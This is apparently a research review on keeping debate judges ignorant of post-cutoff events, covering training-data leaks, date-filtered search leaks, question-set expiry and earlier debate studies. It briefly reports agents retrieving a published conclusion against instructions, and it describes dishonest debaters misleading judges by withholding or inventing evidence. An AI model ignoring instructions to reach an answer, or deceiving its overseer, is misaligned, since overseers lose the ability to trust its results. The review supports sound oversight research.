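Developers usually train a model first on a large body of text (pretraining) and then on instructions, sample answers and people's ratings (post-training). The post-training data can be much newer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists pretraining data up to September 2025 for Nemotron 3 Ultra but post-training data up to May 2026. Grok 4.6's supplementary training used data from as late as June 2026.

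According to Li, Wan and colleagues, OpenAI says only that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data no later than 6 August 2026, so some of the data could be more recent than the model's stated cutoff of 30 April. BioStudyBench treats papers from July 2026 onwards as new to every model it tested, including GPT-6 Astra, because they postdate all the stated cutoffs. There is no evidence that GPT-6 Astra was trained on any of these papers, but its training data could include the earliest ones despite its stated cutoff.

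Sample answers can introduce later facts even when every source document is old enough, because people or newer models write them. *DatedGPT* (2026), which presents a family of models with strict yearly cutoffs, treats existing collections of sample answers as unsuitable for this reason and uses new ones built from each year's documents. The available models with strict cutoffs are small, which limits their use as judges. Qian and colleagues tested three families, including DatedGPT, and found accuracy between 25% and 30% both before and after the cutoffs, which means the models knew almost none of the facts from either period.

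System prompts can mention recent events too. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for the Claude.ai app stating that Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. That prompt would give a judge the result of the 2024 presidential election even if its training data did not include it.

Anyone with a model's weights can also update it by continuing its pretraining on newer text. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this to six open models in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, using web pages collected after the models' cutoffs. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and the average gain was 0.043 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then trained two of the models to follow instructions, and both kept their gains.

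Some of that gain probably came from better guessing, because five of the six models also improved, by 0.028 on average, on questions from pages published after the new training data ended. If an updated judge does better on recent questions, an experimenter therefore can't assume that its training data contained the answers.

Finally, a provider can change the model behind an unchanged name. Li, Wan and colleagues recorded when they used each GPT model for this reason, and Qian and colleagues dropped one model because they couldn't verify which model the service was running. If an experimenter measures a judge's blind accuracy in October and runs the debates in November, the provider might in the meantime have switched to a model whose training data covers October's events.

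### What word probabilities reveal

Researchers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to words can look for its cutoff without asking it anything. They use perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)).

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Text that resembles the training data usually has a lower perplexity.

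In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured a model's perplexity on each month's versions and called the month with the lowest average the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia. A model can have a different effective cutoff for each source, so they ran a separate test with *New York Times* articles.

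The method worked well on models such as Pythia, whose training data included a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia. Perplexity was lowest for that month. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best matched versions from 2019. The researchers traced such mismatches to old pages in new web crawls and to near-identical copies that developers had failed to remove. They could check this because the training data were public. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) presents this access as an advantage of open models such as Ai2's Olmo.

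The effective cutoff is a useful warning when choosing a judge, but it doesn't reliably show that a model lacks knowledge of later events. It identifies the version of a source that the model matches best, not the latest information in the training data. RedPajama's effective cutoff is in 2019, but its training data included the 2023 copy of Wikipedia, so an experimenter who used questions about 2021 might well be testing it on events covered in its training.

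### Separating memory from fresher background knowledge

Backtests of forecasting models raise the same problem, because a drop in accuracy after the cutoff can be mistaken for evidence that the model remembered the earlier outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the outcomes. Relative to human forecasts, four of the five still did better on the earlier questions, by up to 0.061 Brier points. A model's background knowledge is more up to date for events soon after its cutoff, which makes them easier to forecast.

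Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone cannot separate this advantage from leakage, however many questions there are. They propose two kinds of outside information that can. If the cutoff is known, a sudden jump in the error at that date suggests leakage, because background knowledge should go out of date gradually. Alternatively, the researcher can use a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes and calculate

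leakage = (target's change in error across the cutoff) − (second model's change).

The second model has to benefit from fresh background knowledge about as much as the first. When Zhang and Stadie used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, it was too weak to benefit that much, and the estimate of leakage rose misleadingly.

To check the methods, they trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens, except that the documents for one copy stated how the events turned out. That copy's Brier score was better by 0.063 on questions whose outcomes appeared in 64 documents, and by about 0.01 when they appeared in only one. It was no better on questions whose outcomes appeared in none.

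Their model of partial memory shows why even faint traces of the outcome matter. Let h be the probability the forecaster would give without leakage, y the outcome (0 or 1), and w how far memory pulls the forecast towards the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − w)h + wy, so its Brier score falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)². With w = 0.5, the score falls by three-quarters. A judge that has to pick one of two answers is even more sensitive. If it would otherwise give each answer 50%, a pull that moves the correct one to 51% makes it choose correctly every time.

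Among the models current at the time of their study, Zhang and Stadie found a sign of leakage only in GPT-5.5, whose advantage over archived forecasts from related models fell by 0.078 Brier points at its December 2025 cutoff. They found no significant change for three other leading models, although the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11. These methods can help an experimenter compare possible judges, but they estimate an average over many questions, so they can't show that a judge doesn't know a particular answer.

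### Choosing and checking the judge

An experimenter can prevent silent changes to the judge by using a model with downloadable weights, or a dated version that the provider has committed to leaving unchanged. The settings should also stay fixed, because Jia found that loading the same weights at a different numerical precision changed how strongly a model appeared to react to dates in the prompt.

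If a model's weights don't change after release, it can't have learned in training about anything that happened after that date. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026, so its original weights cannot contain the result of an event on 10 September, whatever cutoff its developer states. The system prompt still needs checking, and the result must not have been obvious in advance. Using the release date instead of the stated cutoff leaves a shorter period from which to draw questions, but choosing an older judge can lengthen it.

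If that leaves too few questions, the experimenter can add a buffer to the stated cutoff. Paleka and colleagues suggest a few months, but GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that two or three might not be enough. The buffer should start from the latest date the developer discloses for any training data. For recent models, the resulting date may be only slightly earlier than the release date.

These dates can't replace testing every question on the exact judge that will be used in the debates, with the same version, system prompt and settings. The test should present the same two answers in both orders, with no option to abstain. An older model can serve as a comparison. Li, Wan and colleagues gave the same questions to four Qwen2.5 models released before the months used for this comparison, and these models mostly scored close to chance. If an older model does as well as the judge, the questions are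 probably easy to guess. If the judge does much better, its training data may include some of the answers, or it may be better at guessing.

The experimenter can also check the judge's written reasons claim by claim, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* does for forecasts. If the judge of a debate made a correct claim about a later event that neither debater had mentioned, that would be a strong sign of leakage.

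## When the judge can search: answers that leak through retrieval

A judge whose training data contains nothing about an event can still find the outcome with one web search. It is safest to give the judge no search tool. But people who supervise AI systems can look things up, and an experimenter may want the judge to check background facts, such as how a country elects its president or what a medical term means. The usual compromise is to let the judge search only pages from before the event.

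Asking the judge not to look up the answer is unreliable. Li and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents drawing conclusions for systematic reviews retrieved the published conclusion despite an instruction not to. Open search can also raise scores considerably. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 61 resolved forecasting questions, both with the open web and with a filter that removed later information. The filter cut the models' scores by 25 to 37 points out of 100. GPT-5.4 gave Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026 as exactly $249.41 in all three runs with the open web, but answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40 with the filter.

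### Intended and unintended information

The debaters are supposed to tell the judge about events after its training cutoff. The debate has worked if the honest debater quotes an election result and the judge believes it. But if the judge comes across the result while checking a candidate's age, its correct answer is wrongly credited to the debate.

The date limit should therefore apply to the judge's own searches but not to the debaters' evidence. If the judge needs to verify a quotation, the experimenter can provide a tool that checks only whether the quoted words appear in the debaters' source.

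A debate may also increase the risk that the judge's searches turn up a page containing the answer, because it gives the judge names, figures and phrases from the later source to search for. Before the debate, the judge has only the question to search with.

### An audit of date-restricted search

Google's "before:" operator is supposed to return only pages from before a given date, and DuckDuckGo has a similar date-range filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using resolved Metaculus questions (393 with Google and 389 with DuckDuckGo). A model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers set the date limit to the day the question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question from each engine, about 73,000 in total.

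OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b then read each page alongside the question, its date limit and its answer. It scored the later information on the page from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (reveals the answer). The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | Later information on the page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On the topic, but no help | 98.5 | 98.2 |
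| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1 | 96.1 |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0 | 81.2 |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0 | 54.8 |

About a third of all pages contained information from after the date limit. On Google, the share was 46% for questions that opened in 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. Questions about recent events should therefore leak less often, but some still leak.

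With 100 pages per question, a few scoring errors could inflate the figures in the table. If gpt-oss-120b wrongly gave a 4 to one page in 200, and these errors were independent, about 39% of questions would have at least one such page. Two people checked 134 pages, and the model's scores matched theirs on 76%, counting 0 and 1 as the same score. That sample is too small to rule out an error rate of one in 200, so the true share of questions with a revealing page could be well below 41%.

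The figures also cover every page a search could return, though a judge would read only some of them. In a later experiment, 93 questions that each had at least one revealing page had an average of 2.6. A judge that opened five of the 100 pages at random would find a revealing one at most about 13% of the time. A real judge would open the pages that looked most relevant, which could make the risk much higher.

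### What the leaked pages did to forecasts

The 93 questions all opened in 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's stated cutoff. El Lahib and colleagues had the same model forecast them with different groups of pages from the Google search. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages and 0.242 with only clean ones, barely better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. The score improved to 0.108 when the model saw only the pages rated 3 or 4, an average of about five per question.

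Pages that scored 4 produced a slightly worse result on their own, at 0.129. El Lahib and colleagues think the pages that scored 3 helped by corroborating the answer, so the model relied less on a single passage it might misread. Blocking only the pages that reveal the answer outright would therefore leave in place other leaks that help the model.

The experiment may exaggerate the effect of ordinary leakage. The forecaster received the leaking pages without the 70 or so clean ones that the same searches returned, whereas a judge's searches would usually return a mixture. The scoring model also had access to the outcome, so it may have given high scores to some old pages that suggested the outcome without revealing it. El Lahib and colleagues acknowledge another weakness: the same model did both the scoring and the forecasting, and may have misread pages in the same way each time.

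### How later information gets past a date limit

The most obvious cause is that websites update their pages. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date-limited search returned a missile-launch database that first appeared in 2017, but its maintainers had kept adding launches through 2023. Chai and colleagues describe a similar problem with Yahoo Finance's page of historical share prices, which keeps its address and old date in the search index while its table grows every trading day.

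Sidebars can leak later information even when nobody has changed the article. The North Korea search also returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing later, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. For a question from October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no such war, so a reader could infer that the answer was "no". This kind of leak is hard to filter because no particular sentence contains the answer.

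Finally, the date on a page may be wrong. A question from November 2021 asked whether another country would join NATO before 2024. One of the pages listed its last update as 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. Checking each page's stated date a second time would not have caught this.

### Old pages in a new order

Even when a search returns only old pages, their order can reflect later events, because the search engine ranks them with today's algorithm and data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, and one of the top results explained how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected the date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the COVID-19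 pandemic.

These examples are suggestive but not conclusive, because nobody can now run the same searches on the engine as it was in 2018. But the risk to a debate experiment is clear. Suppose the question is which of two little-known scientists won a prize. If the engine ranks the winner's old pages higher because people have since become interested in them, the judge could choose correctly without reading anything written after the award.

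No filter on individual pages can fix this, because each page really is old. Paleka and colleagues suggest a simple ranking method such as TF-IDF, which counts how often the search words appear on a page and gives more weight to rare words. Another option is to rank pages with an older language model. Either would probably find relevant pages less reliably than a modern search engine.

### Filters that read the page

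Because dates are unreliable, some researchers have a language model read each page before the searching model sees it. Chai and colleagues' filter receives the question, the date limit and the true answer, and removes anything that reveals the answer or carries a later date. In a sample of 150 calls to each tool, it missed 2 of 26 leaks in search results and none of 41 on full pages. One missed result had a publication date of April 2019 but named the top film at the American box office in March 2026.

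About a quarter of the full pages the filter blocked were safe. One was a *Variety* article that predicted the Oscar nominations two days before their announcement. The filter blocked it because the article correctly listed *Bugonia* as a likely nominee for Best Picture. Chai and colleagues accept such errors because a forecaster can usually find similar evidence elsewhere, while a single leak can make forecasting unnecessary.

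For a debate judge, the errors could be more harmful. A filter with access to the answer tends to remove old pages that support the true side and keep those that support the false one, which makes the honest debater's job harder. The judge could also infer the answer from which pages are blocked. Chai and colleagues' tool returns a notice that access is restricted when it blocks a page. A judge that got this notice only when looking up one of two candidates might guess that that candidate had won.

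Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, avoid both problems in their benchmark, FABench. Their reviewing model is not given the question or its answer, so it checks only whether the text was public before the limit. The tool gives the same error message for blocked pages as for pages that fail to load. It also hides the search engine's titles and summaries, which the engine writes after the limit.

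FABench's questions date from 1 July 2026, only months before the experiment, and its web searches used Google's date limit. The reviewer still withheld 16% of 302,561 search results for disclosing later information, which supports El Lahib and colleagues' conclusion that the limit is unreliable. When the same model reviewed 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, it found later information on 14 (about 0.5%) that it had previously let through. At that rate, a judge that received 20 pages would have about a 9% chance of seeing at least one leak, though the leak might not matter. The true rate could be higher, since the second review may have repeated some of the first one's mistakes.

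### Restricted databases and frozen copies

Li and colleagues took a stricter approach for BioStudyBench, whose agents need earlier papers and data documentation to do their analyses. They replaced web search with tools for specific sources, including PubMed, the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. The tools filter records by date, check the dates again, and remove links to later papers that cite a record. Each task also has a blocklist of the target paper's identifiers and its publisher's web addresses. The agent's other programs can connect only to approved sites that provide data or software.

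In 17,429 calls, the tools returned 8,071 records, none dated after the cutoff. After each run, Li and colleagues also looked up every paper the agent had encountered or cited from memory, and flagged any that first became public after the cutoff.

The zero shows that the date check worked, but not that every record was free of later information. A record with an early date can still have newer contents, and Li and colleagues say that an accessible source might contain an answer despite their controls. The tools would also let a debate judge work out the finding from public data, as BioStudyBench's agents do, and the judge would then no longer depend on the debaters. The experimenter should let the judge search the older literature but not download the data.

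A frozen snapshot of web pages excludes all later edits. Wildman, Bosse and colleagues built *Bench to the Future* (2025) by saving tens of thousands of web pages for each forecasting question when they created the question, before anyone knew the outcome. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the second edition, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025 and about 10,100 pages for each. FutureSearch, the company behind the benchmark, has since released a third edition with 2,386 questions.

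A page saved before an event cannot contain its outcome, but the benchmark's search tool ranks the saved pages using live Google results. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that this ranking can leak information about the outcome. The snapshot also doesn't remove later facts from a model's weights, and Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to use such facts on the second edition's questions.

Wang and colleagues removed the ranking leak from FABench's offline archive by ranking pages on their words, using statistics from the archived pages alone. The archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before the limit and 684 old versions of Wikipedia articles. Because the news pages come from Common Crawl, an organisation that continuously collects web pages, an experimenter can build such an archive after the event. The archive's main weakness is coverage. On questions about technology, health and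 culture, it helped models less on its own than when combined with filtered web search, possibly because it lacked the relevant pages from companies and regulators.

### What clean search still changes

Even when no answers leak, search can help the judge guess better. GPT-6 Astra's Brier score improved from about 0.21 to 0.18 when it could search only FABench's archive. The judge might find late polls, a company's guidance to investors or a regulator's published timetable. If its training data ends in June and the question concerns a November election, it could find the autumn polls if its searches were limited to material from before election day, but not if they were limited to material from before June.

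Blind accuracy, which excludes tools, is therefore the wrong baseline for a judge that can search. The experimenter should also measure the judge's accuracy with search but without a debate, and compare its accuracy after a debate with that. The judge may search for different things after reading the arguments, so the experimenter should save every page it opens in both conditions and check whether any of them contains the answer.

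A rough test for leakage is to run the baseline twice, once with an offline archive and once with filtered web search. Wang and colleagues did this with eight models, and filtered search improved the Brier score by at most about 0.012 over the archive. Some of that small improvement may have come from useful old pages that the archive lacked, so leakage probably added little to the models' average accuracy. A judge could still find the answers to a few questions without changing the average much.

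## How soon a question set stops working

Even if nothing leaks through search, a question set can stop working when the experimenter switches to a newer judge. A question about an event works only if the event happened after the judge's training cutoff. The question keeps working indefinitely for a judge with fixed weights, but the training data of each model with a later cutoff may cover more of the events in the set.

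### The supply of usable questions

The supply depends on the number of usable questions per month of events (r), the judge's cutoff (K), a safety buffer in case the stated cutoff is too early (b), and today's date (T):

supply = r(T − K − b).

If the bracket is negative, no usable questions exist yet.

The rate r includes only questions that survive screening, and it varies greatly. Lai and Huang used the same collection of events to build 900 questions about the 13 months to November 2025 (about 69 a month) and 902 about the next five months (about 180 a month). Li and colleagues got 25 tasks from three months of biomedical papers, or about eight a month.

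The table shows the formula's results at the end of November 2026 for three models from Li and colleagues' list of cutoffs, with a two-month buffer. The last two columns use BioStudyBench's rate and FutureBench's more recent rate.

| Judge | Stated cutoff | Months since cutoff | Months left after buffer | Questions at 8.3 a month | Questions at 180 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | 5 | 3 | 25 | 540 |
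| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 42 | 900 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | 14 | 12 | 100 | 2,160 |

A longer buffer removes a larger share of the usable events when a model's cutoff is recent. GPT-5.6 Sol's measured cutoff was four months later than its stated one. Lengthening the buffer to four months would leave Opus 5.5 with one month of events instead of three, and Qwen with ten months instead of twelve.

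By the same formula, an experiment that needs N questions can start no earlier than K + b + N/r. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 780 questions if the experimenter uses different questions with and without the debate. At 180 questions a month, an experiment with Opus 5.5 could start in early January 2027. At BioStudyBench's rate, collecting enough questions would take nearly eight years.

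### One set for several judges

To compare judges fairly, the experimenter has to give them the same questions, but an event after one judge's cutoff may come before another's. Only events after the latest cutoff are new to all of them, so K in the formula becomes that cutoff. Qwen3.8 27B has twelve months of usable events when tested alone but only three when compared with Opus 5.5. The eight models in BioStudyBench have cutoffs spread over nine months, and Li and colleagues used only papers from after the latest cutoff.

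Adding a judge with a later training cutoff can make much of an existing question set unusable. Of the 2,131 papers on Li and colleagues' shortlist, 913 first became public in July 2026, 698 in August and 520 in September. A judge with a cutoff at the end of July would make 43% of them unusable, and one with a cutoff at the end of August, 76%. Li, Wang and colleagues note that the most capable models have the latest cutoffs, and so the fewest usable questions.

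The experimenter could instead give each judge its own set of recent questions and compare how much debate helps each judge. But the sets would differ in difficulty, so a difference between two judges might come from the questions.

### How cutoffs and releases have moved

On a model's release day, question writers can use only events since its cutoff. Paleka and colleagues observed in 2025 that the interval between cutoff and release was shrinking. The table gives stated cutoffs and release dates for selected models, with intervals counted from the end of the cutoff month. For the two Gemini models, the release date is the date of the model card, the developer's summary of the model.

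| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | March 2024 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | June 2024 | April 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | September 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | November 2025 | 13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | November 2025 | 9–10 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 2 |
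| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | September 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | September 2026 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | November 2026 | 4 |

OpenAI's interval between training cutoff and release shrank the most. When GPT-5.1 came out, an experimenter could write questions about more than a year of events after its cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, which left four months of such events at release. Anthropic's interval has mostly been between two and four months since autumn 2025, with no clear trend.

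New models also come out more often. New versions of Opus came about three months apart until February 2026 and about two months apart after that. These intervals are based on Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists some models with dates in their names and others with an earliest retirement date a year after release. However, a new version often keeps the old cutoff. Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 all have training data up to January 2026. All four models in Anthropic's current line-up have June 2026 cutoffs, including Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

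Questions therefore tend to expire in batches. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news report on Claude Opus 5, gives the model's cutoff as May 2026. An experimenter who replaced Fable 5 with Opus 5 on the day Opus 5 was released, 24 July, went from nearly six months of usable events to less than two, or to none with a two-month buffer. Some gaps between cutoffs are much larger. GPT-5.1's stated cutoff is September 2024 and GPT-5.6 Sol's is February 2026, so switching from the first to the second would put every question about the events of 2025 out of date.

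The effect of a new cutoff may also depend on the subject. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* gives a cutoff of March 2026 but warns that the model's knowledge of some domains may stop in January 2025. Questions in those domains could keep working for much longer, but an experimenter would have to test this.

A question set can stop working before its builders finish writing the paper about it. FutureBench's newest questions concern April 2026. By November, when Lai and Huang were finishing their paper, the stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 covered every month in the benchmark.

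### How much of an expired set a judge knows

A judge may know little about an event that happened before its cutoff, so an expired question set can keep some of its value. FutureBench's older questions, about events between January 2020 and April 2024, give a rough idea of how much value remains. The table compares results on these questions with results on questions about events after the models' cutoffs. Blind accuracy is in percent, and the knowledge gap is in percentage points.

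| Model | Blind accuracy, older events | Blind accuracy, later events | Knowledge gap, older events | Knowledge gap, later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.0 | 1.3 | 36 | 81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.5 | 1.8 | 30 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59.8 | 4.8 | 24 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 62.4 | 10.0 | 23 | 76 |
| GPT-5.1 | 77.9 | 4.6 | 14 | 82 |

The gap was more than 80% smaller on the older events than on the later ones for GPT-5.1, and more than 50% smaller for DeepSeek-V3. These questions were open-ended, and blind accuracy would be higher in a debate with two options. A judge that could answer 41% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score about 70%, and one that could answer 78% would score 89%.

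The experimenter could keep only the questions that the judge gets wrong, which would leave 1,076 of the 1,825 for DeepSeek-V3 and 403 for GPT-5.1. But a single wrong answer is weak evidence that the judge doesn't know about the event. Even when GPT-5.1 could not answer a question unaided, it rejected false reports about these older events more often than false reports about later ones.

### What a decay curve would need

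These figures do not show how the gap shrinks as the judge's cutoff moves further past the events. FutureBench compares two different sets of questions and reports only one figure per model for the older set, which covers events from two months to more than four years before the cutoffs.

A set that has just expired may still be more useful than the table suggests. People keep writing about an event for years, so training data that ends a month later contains only the first reports. Zhang and Stadie's model gained far less from outcomes that appeared in a single training document than from those that appeared in many. But current models may retain more from a few reports than the models in FutureBench did.

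Öncel and colleagues came closer to measuring expiry by testing the same models on the same questions before and after training them on newer text. On true-or-false questions about events after the original cutoff, accuracy rose by 12.2 points in OLMo2-7B and 1.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, and fell by 1.1 points in Llama 3.2 1B. These averages combine many changes in both directions. OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 25.3% of the questions and from right to wrong on 13.1%, so an experimenter cannot infer from a higher average that a particular question has expired.

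A developer's own update would probably teach a model more than the updates Öncel and colleagues ran, which used up to 40 billion tokens of new text, while the models' original training used between 2 and 15 trillion. They also tested each model only once after the update, so their results don't show how its performance changed along the way.

To draw the curve, researchers would give the same dated questions to successive models from one developer, some with cutoffs before the events and others with cutoffs one, six or twelve months after them. Newer models may also guess better, so the researchers would need a second set of questions about events that none of the models could have read about. Subtracting the improvement on the second set from that on the first would roughly isolate the effect of the training data. Researchers could start with FutureBench's 1,802 later questions, which six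 models with earlier cutoffs have already answered, and give them to newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### Renewing the set

The most direct remedy is to write new questions. Lai and Huang recommend testing each new model on both the old questions and a new set, and reporting the results separately, because the new questions differ from the old ones in difficulty as well as in the period they cover.

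Their own results suggest the size of such a change. Under the same prompt, all six models adopted a share of false answers that was two to four points higher on the 902 newest questions than on the 900 before them. Nearly all the events in both batches came after the models' cutoffs, so the questions themselves probably account for much of the difference. Carro and colleagues' debate experiment produced changes of a similar size in some judges, and a researcher who changed the questions between two experiments could easily mistake one effect for the other.

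An older judge can help separate them if its cutoff precedes both sets. Suppose its blind accuracy is 50% on last year's questions and 56% on this year's. Its weights have not changed, so the new questions must be easier for it to guess, by about six points. This correction is only approximate for other judges, because different questions may be easy for them.

Li and colleagues expect to reuse their pipeline to collect new papers for each generation of models. Much of the screening is automatic, but 25 tasks every three months would be too few for most debate experiments. The screening may also become stricter, because if a better forecaster replaces GPT-6 Sol, it will guess more of the findings correctly and the remaining ones will be more surprising.

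### Keeping an old judge

The experimenter could instead keep the same judge and let the questions accumulate. Each month adds r new questions, and none of the old ones expire.

A hosted model, which runs only on a company's servers, is a poor choice for this because developers retire old models. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice and acknowledges that retirement interrupts researchers' comparative studies. Its regular service offered Claude Opus 3 for about 22 months and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for only 14. Google could shut down Gemini 2.5 Flash as early as a year after its release, according to *Gemini 弃用*, the Chinese version of its retirement schedule.

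OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o mini, the judge in Guo and colleagues' news experiment, on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. It will shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April. The tracking site endoflife.date lists o4-mini as shut down in October 2026. After April, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick will be the only models from FutureBench that researchers can be sure of running, because anyone can download their weights.

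Some models remain usable after retirement. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model, and Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available since retiring it. Opus 3's training data ends in August 2023, so experimenters can draw on more than three years of later events. But Anthropic says that the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number, so experimenters can't count on other models staying available.

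Downloadable weights keep an old judge accessible, but it still falls behind newer models in ability. Qwen3.8 27B has the earliest cutoff in BioStudyBench and the lowest pass rate with data, at 56.0%, compared with 94.7% for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Its age may explain the low score, but so may its fairly small size, and analysing data is a different skill from judging a debate. Still, a judge that struggles to follow the arguments can make debate look useless, as may have happened with Gemma 7B.

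Some difference in ability between an old judge and newer debaters makes the experiment more realistic, because the judge stands in for a person who supervises more capable systems. The experimenter can check whether the difference has become too large by measuring the judge's informed accuracy on each new batch of questions. If the judge can no longer find the answer when it has the source, it is too weak. More of the judge's beliefs also become outdated as officeholders, prices and rules change, so the experimenter will have to discard more questions on which it starts out favouring the wrong answer.

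### Models trained up to a chosen date

Researchers can also train a model only on text from before a date they choose. If they chose the end of 2022, they would immediately have nearly four years of later events to draw on. A family of such models, trained the same way but with different end dates, would be well suited to measuring the decay curve, because the models would differ in little except their cutoffs.

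*DatedGPT* provides such a family, but its small models did about as well as guessing in Qian and colleagues' tests, so they are unlikely to follow a debate about a scientific paper. A stronger family would need a full training run for each date and sample answers free of later facts.

Until someone trains one, the most practical choice is probably a capable model with downloadable weights. The experimenter can keep it as the judge for about a year while adding new questions, then run the old and new judges on the same recent questions before switching.

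## Using new events in a debate, compared with hidden and invented texts

A search of arXiv found no debate or consultancy experiment that used post-cutoff questions, though one may have been published elsewhere. Researchers have usually created the knowledge gap by hiding a text from the judge, and less often by inventing one. Their results suggest how much a debate can help a judge that lacks the relevant knowledge, and which details an experiment on new events would have to get right.

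### Debates about a hidden story

Most of this work uses QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them old science-fiction stories. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only the question, two answers and any passages the debaters quote. According to Kenton and colleagues, the earliest such experiments, in which people debated for one or two turns, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

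In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) let the debates run longer and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. They chose questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that readers with unlimited time got right. They left out questions that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. In 91% of debates, the judges started with almost no opinion, giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%.

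The judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because the debaters considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong. The debaters quoted only 3.5% of a story on average, so the judges saw little of its text. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, often by withholding a passage that an opponent would have quoted.

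When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, and it was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. When it was a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got much better results from models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a model rated most persuasive. The table shows the judges' accuracy in percent.

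| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 75.6 | 92.5 |
| People | 60 | 78 | 88 | about 89 |

The 89% comes from readers in the original QuALITY study, and Khan's team expected the true figure for their own questions to be at least that high. People who saw only the question scored 60%, so the wording of some questions or answers presumably helped them guess. More persuasive debaters improved the model judge's accuracy, while more persuasive consultants reduced it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later trained debaters against copies of themselves, again with the text hidden from the judge.

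These debates depended on a tool that marks a quotation as verified if its words match the story exactly. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot and the judge could not tell. Even with the tool, the model judges tended to neglect verified quotations until the researchers rewrote the prompt.

### Debates with nothing hidden

These gains do not reliably extend to tasks in which the judge sees everything the debaters see. On the three tasks with a hidden article, debate usually helped Kenton and colleagues' judges, but they did better when they read the article instead. On mathematics, logic and general knowledge questions without an article, debate helped GPT-3.5 judges slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro judges, and made judges using Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was also the debater, less accurate.

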